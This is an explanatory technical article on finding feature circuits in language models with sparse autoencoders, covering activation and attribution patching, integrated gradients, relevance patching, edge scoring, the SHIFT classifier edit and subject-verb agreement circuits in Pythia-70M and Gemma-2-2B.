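# Finding and editing feature circuits in language models, with and without labelled data

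## What a feature circuit is, and what counts as supervision

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its outputs are easier to observe than to explain, because the computation that produces them consists of long lists of unlabelled numbers. A feature circuit partly explains how the model produces one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. It is a small graph whose nodes are internal features of the model, each ideally standing for a single concept ("plural noun", "female name"), and whose edges are the causal connections between those features. If the graph is right, deleting its features should destroy the behaviour, and keeping only its features should preserve most of it.

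Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, computed such graphs for behaviours that people specified with examples and for behaviours that an algorithm found in raw text. They also edited a classifier by deleting features from its graph. They studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

### Inside the model

Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B are both transformers, like nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70M and 26 in Gemma-2-2B. The numbers an input produces at a particular point in the network are called activations. They depend on the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

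Each token position has its own residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, which is how a verb can depend on a subject six words back, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Leaving aside a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as a plain sum:

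new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last block, the vector is the token's original embedding plus everything the blocks have added. Because this is a sum, it makes sense to ask what any one term contributed.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious unit to study is the neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation vector. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

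The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space instead of its own coordinate. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a minimal example with three colours in two dimensions. The three colour directions are 120 degrees apart, so pure red at strength 1 measures 1 along the red direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings and leaves only red. Neither coordinate represents a single colour, but the network can still recover each colour when it appears alone. If all three colours are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, so superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

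Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn this arrangement on their own. They trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also shows up at about 0.31 of its strength on each neighbour. This interference causes errors unless the network filters it out. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially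 with n.

It is less certain how far this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise from their toy models, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out, features may lie at an angle to the coordinate axes even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. The distinction matters less for feature circuits than it might seem, because in both cases the meaningful directions are not the coordinate axes and have to be found.

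### Sparse autoencoders

The tool that Marks and colleagues use to find them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained separately from the language model. It rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, which is a fixed direction of length 1. Its coefficient fᵢ(x) is never negative and measures how strongly the feature is active on this input. The vector b is a constant bias, and ε(x) is the SAE error, the part of the activation that the features and bias don't reconstruct. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and it contains many more features than the activation has dimensions. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 features per activation dimension. For Gemma, they used SAEs with 16,384 features each from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

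With so many directions on offer, countless combinations would add up to any given x. The training loss picks out combinations that use few features. In its standard form it is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, meaning everything in the formula above except the error. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the other penalises the total amount of feature activation. Simply counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

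In a three-dimensional example, the activation x = (1.4, 2.2, 1.0) has only two active dictionary features. The first has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 2, so it contributes (1.2, 1.6, 0). The second has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 1, so it contributes (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding a bias of (0.1, 0.1, 0) gives the reconstruction (1.3, 2.3, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). With λ = 0.1, the value that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia, the loss is 0.06 for the squared error plus 0.3 for the activations, or 0.36.

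In the same example, lowering the larger activation from 2 to 1.95 raises the reconstruction error slightly, to 0.0605, but the penalty falls to 0.295 and the total drops to 0.3555. Training therefore favors underestimating how strongly a feature is present, an effect known as shrinkage. The penalty is also why the directions must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could double every direction and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

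The reconstruction error is not small, even though the SAEs account for 85 to 96% of the variance in Pythia's residual stream, with an average of 54 to 108 features active per token. When Marks and colleagues replaced the real activation after layer 3 with its reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.58 nats, so the correct next token kept, on (geometric) average, only about 56% of its former probability. Without the errors, the circuit would describe a noticeably worse model, so Marks and colleagues keep each error as a node alongside the features. Each error node is a whole, uninterpreted vector that marks where something causally relevant happens that the dictionary has not captured.

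Marks and colleagues had people rate the interpretability of neurons and features in Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Among the units with the largest effect on a classifier of professions, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5. The paper calls the raters "crowdworkers", but they were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, a more practised group than that word suggests. The comparison also somewhat favours features, because its "neurons" include coordinates of the residual stream, where nothing in the architecture gives the axes a special role. Neurons inside an MLP block, just after its nonlinearity, are more likely to be meaningful, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are sparse when described in terms of neurons, so the choice of features over neurons is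 not settled.

According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, so a dictionary is not a fixed inventory of what the model contains. They report that the frequent and semantically clear features are the most stable. A feature can also fail to fire on inputs that fit its description. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not fire on the word "short" because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of the broader feature's direction. A name like "plural noun detector" therefore summarizes when the feature usually fires, and the exceptions can matter.

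### From features to circuits

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of some of its components and the connections that carry information between them. The idea is older than sparse autoencoders. Researchers began with attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons because the architecture already defines them, so finding them requires no training. Each head also adds its own output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can overwrite that output and observe the effect.

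The best-known result of this kind concerns repetition. A model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. In a small two-layer model, two heads and the connection between them explain this behaviour. A head in the earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position holding C also records the B before it. At the second B, a head in the later layer (an "induction head") attends to the position where B is recorded as the previous token, and raises the probability of the token there, C.

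Most behaviours do not divide so neatly between architectural components. Heads and MLP blocks are polysemantic too. A circuit made of them shows which components take part in a behaviour but not what information they carry, and deleting a head to change one behaviour also removes whatever else the head does. A feature circuit has finer-grained nodes. Marks and colleagues treat the activation of every SAE feature, and every SAE error, as a variable in the model's computation, and they keep those with a large indirect effect. A node's indirect effect is the change in some number computed from the model's output when only that node is set to another value. Where sentences share a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.

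Circuits also differ in scope. Barez and colleagues distinguish task-level circuits, which average over a dataset, from query-level circuits, which explain one prompt. Most results from Marks and colleagues are task-level. Query-level work usually uses transcoders, sparse networks that replace the MLP blocks.

### Where human labels enter

People can add their own knowledge to a feature-circuit study when they train the dictionary, specify the behaviour, choose the metric (the number the circuit has to explain), name the features or judge an edit. A study can use labels at some of these steps and not others, so "supervised" and "unsupervised" are too coarse to describe the method as a whole.

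Training the dictionary requires no labelled data. Marks and colleagues trained the Pythia SAEs on about 2 billion tokens from The Pile, a general text corpus, with the model's activations as the only target. They then used the same dictionaries in every experiment on that model, whether or not the experiment used labels.

The experiments differ most in how they specify the behaviour. The most demanding way is to use contrastive pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the property under study, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Everything the prompts share drops out of the comparison, so the circuit is almost entirely about grammatical number, but someone has to know beforehand to vary that property. Class labels are less demanding. Labelling a set of biographies "professor" or "nurse" specifies the outcome to explain, but not which words in the biography produce it. There is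 no matching prompt to compare against, so the method measures what happens when a feature is set to zero. With raw text, nobody specifies a behaviour, and an algorithm groups the places where the model seems to be doing similar work.

The metric follows from that choice, and even the unsupervised setting has a target. For the contrastive pairs, a person chooses which two verb forms to compare, and the metric is log P("are") − log P("is"). For the classifier, it is the negative log probability of the correct profession. For the clustered text, it is −log P(y|x), where y is the token that came next in the document. No annotator supplied y, but it is still a right answer from outside the model, and the model's original training used the same target. "Self-supervised" would be more exact than "entirely unsupervised", the term in the paper's abstract.

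Before clustering, the pipeline keeps only the tokens that Pythia-70M predicts correctly and confidently. The loss must be at most 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment, so the model must give the right token a probability of at least 90% or 74%. The resulting clusters therefore exclude the model's systematic mistakes, which somebody auditing it would probably care about more than what it gets right.

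People name the features after the circuit has been found, and the calculations that find it don't use the names. To name a feature, a person looks at the passages where it fires most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely, then writes a description. This takes skill, and annotators make predictable mistakes. Marks and colleagues noticed that annotators tended to label features by topic ("text about politics") and miss grammatical roles ("plural nouns"), which are what matter in a circuit for subject-verb agreement.

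Supervision can also enter when someone judges which edits to make. In SHIFT, the editing method of Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the features in a classifier's circuit and removes those irrelevant to the task. Their test case is a profession classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. SHIFT uses the profession labels to train the classifier and compute its circuit. It uses no gender labels, and no examples of male nurses or female professors that could help distinguish profession from gender. Instead, a person judges each feature, making a few dozen judgements in all, which reduces the supervision needed but does not eliminate it.

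Testing the edit did require gender labels. Marks and colleagues measured success on a balanced set that contains all four combinations of gender and profession. For Gemma, they also used that set to choose which layer the classifier reads from, picking the layer where the unedited classifier generalised worst to leave the most room for improvement. They disclose this choice and tuned nothing else on the balanced set. A user with no gender labels could make the edit but would have no comparable way to check that it worked.

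| Where people can add knowledge | Contrastive pairs (verb agreement) | Class labels (profession classifier, SHIFT) | Clustered raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | No labels | No labels | No labels |
| Specifying the behaviour | Prompts differing in one chosen property | Profession labels; no gender labels | An algorithm groups the text |
| Metric | Difference between two chosen verb forms | Log probability of the correct profession | Log probability of the actual next token |
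| Naming the features | By hand | By hand, to decide what to remove | By hand for a few examples; the rest unnamed |
| Judging an edit | No edit | Human opinion on each feature; gender labels to measure the result | No edit |

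## How features and their connections are scored

Once there is a dictionary, a set of prompts and a metric, the remaining problem is to find the few features that matter among hundreds of thousands. Marks and colleagues do this by giving every node and every connection a score, which estimates how much the metric would change if that node, or the signal along that connection, took a different value. Their algorithm keeps the nodes and connections with large scores and discards the rest.

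### The indirect effect

Take "The teacher" as the clean prompt, "The teachers" as the patch prompt, and m = log P("are") − log P("is") as the metric. Let a be any node, for instance a plural-noun feature at the second token. Its indirect effect is

IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

In the intervention do(a = a_patch), the experimenter runs the model on "The teacher", replaces a with its value on "The teachers", and recomputes everything downstream. If the metric rises from −2 to −1.2, the indirect effect is 0.8, and patching this one feature has multiplied the odds of "are" against "is" by about 2.2. Measuring effects this way is called activation patching.

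The effect of changing a feature includes its indirect effects through later features. If a feature in layer 2 affects the output only through a feature in layer 4, its influence counts towards both features' scores. The scores of a circuit's nodes therefore aren't shares of the total difference between the two prompts, and don't add up to it.

Exact measurement takes one run of the model per node. The 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M contain about 620,000 features between them. Most are inactive on any given token, and patching a feature that is zero on both prompts does nothing. Still, the averages that Marks and colleagues report add up to about 1,900 active features per token, or some 11,000 for a prompt of six tokens. That many runs for one pair of prompts is feasible on a model this small, but the computation soon becomes impractical with hundreds of pairs or a bigger model.

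### Making features part of the computation

Gradients avoid this problem. A gradient measures how fast the metric changes as some internal quantity changes, and one backward pass through the network (backpropagation) gives the gradient for every quantity in it. SAE features are not among those quantities because the SAE sits outside the language model, so Marks and colleagues first insert it. Wherever they have an SAE, they replace the activation x with the sum of the SAE's features, bias and error ε. The sum equals x, so the model's output does not change, but the software that computes gradients now has a separate variable for each feature and each error and returns a gradient for each.

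The error term is ε = x − x̂, where x is the model's activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. When the activation is written as x̂ + ε, changing a feature changes x̂ and shifts ε by the same amount in the opposite direction. If gradients flow through both terms, they cancel, and every feature gets a gradient of zero. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating ε as a constant during the backward pass.

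Because the stop-gradient freezes the error, gradients can reach earlier layers only through the SAE, which distorts them. To correct this, Marks and colleagues add a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the reassembled activation directly onto the original activation, x. Earlier layers then receive the same gradients as in the unmodified model.

The paper also mentions, but does not use, a simpler way to get the same numbers. By the chain rule, a feature's gradient is the dot product of the activation's gradient with the feature's direction, and the error's gradient is the activation's gradient itself. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the first feature had direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 2, the second had direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 1, and the error was (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Suppose the gradient of the metric at this activation is (0.5, 0, −1). Then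 the features have gradients 0.3 and −0.8. Removing the first feature should change the metric by about −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, removing the second by +0.8, and removing the error by +0.15. The error's score is on the same scale as the features' scores, so the error can be a node in the circuit even though it is uninterpreted.

### Estimating every effect at once

The cheapest estimate is attribution patching. The algorithm runs the model on both prompts and stores the value of every node. It then runs one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt, and multiplies each node's gradient by the difference between its two stored values:

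IE_atp(a) = ∇ₐm (at a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

A feature's score is the product of two numbers, and an error node's score is the dot product of two vectors. Scoring every node in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate because its formula assumes the metric keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean value. Suppose the metric is m = min(a, 1), which stops increasing once the feature's activation a reaches 1, and patching changes a from 3 to 0. The metric falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0. The circuit would then omit the feature because it was too strongly active, even though it fully determines the output.

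Marks and colleagues therefore use a version of integrated gradients in their experiments. Instead of one gradient at the clean value, it averages N = 10 gradients at evenly spaced points on the way between the two values:

IE_ig(a) = (1/N) · Σ_α ∇ₐm (at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean), with α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the four points below 1 and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. This overshoots by a fifth but is far better than zero. The overshoot comes from the coarse spacing, and with 100 points the estimate is −1.02. It also depends on which end of the path the sum leaves out. The formula in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* includes the clean end and omits the other, which would give −0.9 for the same change.

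The earlier preprint by Marks and colleagues omits the factor 1/N from this formula. The omission doesn't change the ranking of the nodes, but it makes every score ten times as large, which matters when reusing a threshold.

Attribution patching can also badly overestimate an effect. If a goes from 0 to 3 instead, the gradient at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is 3, while the true effect is 1. The estimate depends on which prompt supplies the gradient, and papers differ in which they use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and estimates the effect of restoring the clean values, the reverse of patching corrupted values into a clean run.

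Marks and colleagues compared approximate and exact effects for every SAE feature and SAE error at every token position, using 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates subject and verb. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated the true effects in the layer 0 MLP block and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients improved the estimates there considerably. The comparison consists of scatter plots from a single task, without summary statistics, so it shows where the errors occur more clearly than how large they are.

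The location of the errors fits what others have found for whole components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) follows the researcher Neel Nanda in attributing the errors in the residual stream to the size of its activations and to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread. Replacing a large part of the vector also changes the rescaling, which a linear approximation doesn't capture. Layer 0's MLP is a special case because, in GPT-2 Small at least, it works as an extension of the token embedding, so nearly everything the model does with a word depends on it.

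With integrated gradients, two nodes can't share a pass if one is downstream of the other, because changing the upstream node would also change the downstream one and move it off its assigned point on the path. The algorithm therefore has to work through the network one stage at a time, computing ten gradients at each. For 19 dictionaries, that takes up to 190 backward passes, while attribution patching needs one. This is still far fewer than ten thousand, but the number grows with the depth of the model.

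Interpolating the input embeddings instead of the node avoids the stage-by-stage work, because each of the ten passes then yields gradients for the whole network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that this common variant is flawed because it averages the gradients as if a node's value changed in equal steps as the input does, which it may not. A third variant, conductance, corrects this by weighting each gradient by how much the node's value changed at that step. All three are called "integrated gradients", but a result for one may not hold for the others.

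### Pairs, single prompts and token positions

The formulas so far assume a contrastive pair. For single prompts, as with the profession classifier and the clustered text, Marks and colleagues put zero in place of a_patch:

IE(a) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Both approximations carry over with a_patch = 0. For attribution patching, the score becomes minus the gradient times the feature's activation.

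Scoring features with zero ablation on a single prompt, rather than with a contrastive pair, changes which features can appear in a circuit. A feature indicating that a verb comes next drops out of an agreement circuit when scored with a contrastive pair, because it is equally active on both prompts, but it scores highly with zero ablation. However, zero ablation always gives a score of zero to a feature that is inactive on the prompt, so it can't detect that the model's answer depends on something being absent. A contrastive pair can detect this if the feature is active on the other prompt.

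Marks and colleagues handle token positions differently in templated prompts and free text. In templated prompts, each position has its own nodes, and they average each node's effect over the examples. In free text, positions don't correspond across documents, so they sum a feature's effects over all positions in a document and then average over documents. The feature therefore appears in the circuit only once.

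Summing a feature's effects across tokens loses the information about where it acts, and effects of opposite sign can cancel. A feature with an effect of +0.3 at one token and −0.2 at another gets a node score of 0.1. Effects that are each too small to notice can also add up, so fifty effects of 0.01 in a long document give a score of 0.5. Scores from templated and free text are therefore not on a common scale.

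### The node threshold

After averaging, the algorithm keeps every node whose score exceeds a threshold T_N in absolute value. This also keeps nodes that push the model towards the wrong answer, which the paper's diagrams show in red. Because the algorithm averages before taking the absolute value, it drops a feature that contributes +0.3 on half the examples and −0.3 on the other half, since its average score is zero.

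When the metric is the difference in log probability between two verb forms, a node with a score of 0.1 changes the odds between them by about 11% on its own. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, which gave them 86 nodes, and 0.2 for simple agreement. For Gemma, they used thresholds between 0.073 and 0.5.

They chose these thresholds by hand, to get a graph small enough to annotate that still showed every type of feature involved. This is reasonable for a diagram, but it means the size of a published circuit partly reflects a decision about presentation, so a circuit of 86 nodes doesn't show that the model uses 86 features for the task. To test how well circuits account for a behaviour, they varied the threshold over a wide range.

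### Scoring the edges

A circuit needs connections as well as nodes. Once it has the nodes, the algorithm estimates which of them influence the metric through which others, and it has to avoid counting the same influence twice.

Let u be an upstream node and d a downstream one. Some of u's influence on d is direct, and some passes through nodes in between. Marks and colleagues define the weight of the edge from u to d by a double intervention. They work out what value d would take on the clean prompt if u had its patch value while every node between them kept its clean value. They then set d to that value and see how far the metric moves. Again they approximate this with gradients:

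IE(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d (intermediate nodes fixed) · (u_patch − u_clean)

From right to left, the formula multiplies how much u changes, how strongly d responds directly to u, and how strongly the metric responds to d. In practice, a stop-gradient on all intermediate nodes holds them fixed during the backward pass.

The stop-gradient prevents the same effect from being counted on two edges. For example, suppose u rises from 0 to 2 and there is one intermediate node, w = 0.4·u. Let d = 0.5·u + w, and let the metric rise by 0.6 for each unit of d. The stop-gradient holds w fixed, so the edge u → d has weight 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6. Since w rises by 0.8, the edge w → d has weight 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two weights add up to 1.08, the full change that reaches the metric through d. Without the stop-gradient, the edge u → d would have weight 1.08, which includes the 0.48 already counted on w → d.

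Error nodes are harder to handle as endpoints because they are vectors. Computing how each coordinate of an error responds to u would take a separate backward pass per coordinate, and Pythia-70M's activations have 512 coordinates. Marks and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. They compute the gradient of the metric with respect to the error, treat it as a constant, and take its dot product with the error. One more backward pass then gives the gradient of this single number with respect to u.

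An edge stays in the circuit if the absolute value of its weight exceeds the edge threshold T_E. In most of the published circuits, T_E is about a tenth of the node threshold T_N, for instance T_E = 0.01 and T_N = 0.1. The exception is a circuit for predicting the word "to" before an infinitive, which uses T_N = 0.25 and T_E = 0.001.

There is more reason to doubt the edge weights than the node scores. As published, the edge formula takes both gradients at the clean values, with no averaging along a path, so it can miss the effects of saturated features, as attribution patching can. The paper checks node scores against exact interventions but reports no such check for edges.

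*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* provides some support for holding the intermediate nodes fixed. It scored the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on the same agreement tasks, with and without stop-gradients on the MLP layers in between. Stop-gradients gave better circuits. About 100,000 edges were enough to preserve over 80% of the model's performance. No equivalent test exists for SAE features, but the argument about double counting applies to them as well as to neurons.

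### Relevance patching

Integrated gradients improves accuracy by using extra passes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in August 2025 to get this accuracy from a single pass. RelP keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an image classifier's decision back to the pixels.

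RelP runs the ordinary model forwards and a simplified one backwards. Layer normalisation divides by a number computed from the input, and RelP treats that number as a constant. An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and RelP treats this factor as a constant too. These operations are therefore linear in the simplified model, which still gives the same output as the ordinary one for this prompt.

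The toy metric min(a, 1) equals a times a factor, which is 1/3 at a = 3. If the factor is held constant, the slope is 1/3 and the estimated effect of setting a to zero is 1/3 × (−3) = −1, which is exact. The method replaces the slope of the curve at the clean value with the slope of the line from the origin to that point. The estimate is no longer exact when the patch value isn't zero. If a goes from 3 to 0.5, the true effect is −0.5 and the same rule gives −0.83, while attribution patching would still give 0.

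Models with gated MLPs, such as Gemma and Llama, need one more correction because these MLPs multiply together two quantities that both depend on the input. If the quantities are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at every such product so that the credits add up to the output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The patch prompt swaps the two people's roles. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects in five of their eight models, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching first.

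| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP does better in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, and the gain is often very large for MLP outputs. It does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is discouraging for its use on frontier models. A method that estimated every effect at exactly twice its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

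These are effects of whole components, but a feature circuit requires the effects of individual features, for which the evidence is indirect and the gains are smaller. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the Pythia-70M dictionaries of Marks and colleagues to rebuild the agreement circuits with RelP scores. The new circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, meaning that they preserved about as much of the model's performance. RelP did better when the nodes were neurons, and also for feature circuits without the attention and MLP errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found much the same in Llama 3.1 8B, where RelP was slightly better for SAEs on MLP outputs, no better for SAEs on the residual stream, and clearly better for MLP neurons. For SAE features, then, the main benefit of RelP is that it needs one backward pass, while integrated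 gradients needs at least ten.

Integrated gradients is a weaker baseline than even that comparison suggests. The same study tested RelP on a public benchmark that measures how far circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks fall short of perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes (lower is better). On Llama 3.1, the version of integrated gradients that Marks and colleagues use averaged 0.16, and the version that interpolates the inputs averaged 0.10. The paper describes RelP as the best-performing method on the benchmark, but its average of 0.08 only ties with plain attribution patching, the simplest method. A more accurate estimate of each component's effect evidently doesn't guarantee a better circuit, perhaps because a circuit depends on many components acting together while each score concerns only one.

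### Correcting the error, or doing without a patch

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and estimate its error. If patching changes an activation by δ, the leading part of what attribution patching misses is

½ · δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, a measure of its curvature. For m = a² and a change from 1 to 2, attribution patching gives 2, the correction adds 1, and the sum is the true effect of 3. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate gives a reliability score, here 0.5. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

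Their most useful finding is that the error arises from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature takes little compute, but it produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. An error that arises in the rest of the network is consistent with attribution patching doing worst in the early layers, which have the most network after them.

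The correction takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. Splitting the change into several steps and correcting each one improves accuracy, and using five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of that size. On smaller models, their method did better than integrated gradients in the hardest setting with less than a third of the compute.

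The one-step correction would not have fixed the toy example, however. At a = 3, the function min(a, 1) has no slope and no curvature, so the correction adds zero to an estimate of zero. Only the multi-step version, which samples the path much as integrated gradients does, would detect the effect. This matters for feature circuits because many SAEs have this kind of kink in their encoders. Zhang and Wang note the extra curvature it introduces and leave SAE features to future work. Their correction also applies to one component at a time, which is practical for a few hundred attention heads but much less so for ten thousand active features.

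In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) don't use a patch prompt because, they argue, the circuit a researcher finds depends on the contrast the researcher chose. Their method computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases of each prompt, then averages over the paraphrases to suppress the effects of particular wordings. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that the gradients for different prompts share within each layer's attention or MLP block. A head or MLP matrix scores highly if the gradients in its block agree with one another and it accounts for a large part of those shared directions.

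On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the resulting rankings matched or beat those from attribution patching and related methods. The method still needs someone to define the task and supply paraphrases, so it replaces one kind of human input with another. It also ranks only 168 units in GPT-2 Small, each made up of particular weights in the model. SAE features aren't made up of the language model's weights, so the method would have to be reformulated to score them.

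## Circuits from labelled contrasts: subject-verb agreement

A present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number, even when other words come between them. Agreement is a convenient test case for finding circuits because changing one noun produces a contrastive pair, each prompt has a single right answer, and small models can do the task. Marks and colleagues used four versions of the task on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with prompts adapted from Finlayson and colleagues.

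| Task | Clean prompt | Patch prompt | Verb forms (clean / patch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

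Agreement within a relative clause is much like the simple task, because the verb directly follows its own subject. The two "across" tasks put another noun between the subject and the verb. In the relative-clause example, the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong form.

The metric is again the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which reuses these tasks, reports a split of 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 others for testing it.

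### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset at that token position, then run the model. The average covers singular and plural subjects alike. It therefore removes the information about number but keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

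where m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit intact, m(M) is that of the full model, and m(∅) is that of the model with every node at its average. The ideal is 1. Completeness uses the same formula with the roles reversed, so that the circuit is ablated and everything else stays intact. Its ideal is 0, which means that lower is better.

Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 3.0 nats on average, and by 0.2 nats when every node is set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives 2.3, its faithfulness is (2.3 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.75. If the model without the circuit gives 0.48, the completeness is 0.28 / 2.8 = 0.1. Both scores can fall outside 0 to 1. For example, a circuit that omits nodes pushing towards the wrong verb can do better than the full model, and if it gave 3.28 nats, its faithfulness would be 1.1.

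A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the information about number passes through three features in a row. A circuit containing only the last feature has perfect completeness, because ablating that feature blocks the information. Its faithfulness is zero, because the feature receives no information about number once the other two are ablated. If the model instead has two separate routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own, a circuit containing only one of them has perfect faithfulness but a completeness of 1, the worst score, because the other route still produces the answer.

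### How many nodes it takes

On average across the four tasks, about 100 nodes explain most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explain most of Gemma-2-2B's. When Marks and colleagues applied the same method to neurons, they needed around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance.

The feature circuits have an advantage in this comparison because their nodes include SAE errors. An error node in Pythia is a vector of 512 numbers, so three of them contain about as many values as 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repeat the test without the error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries does limited damage. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupts the model and limits how faithful any circuit can be, however many features it has, because later layers read from that stream and lose whatever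 its dictionaries miss. A circuit of 100 nodes that explains most of the behaviour can therefore rely partly on errors, which are not interpretable features.

The completeness results are less open to this objection. Ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminates the model's performance on the task, even with every SAE error left in place. Achieving the same effect by ablating neurons takes hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The small number of nodes is not very surprising, because a single bottleneck is enough to produce a low completeness score, as in the chain of three features. It is more informative that the errors could not make up for the loss. If they had contained a usable second copy of the subject's number, the model would still have chosen the right verb.

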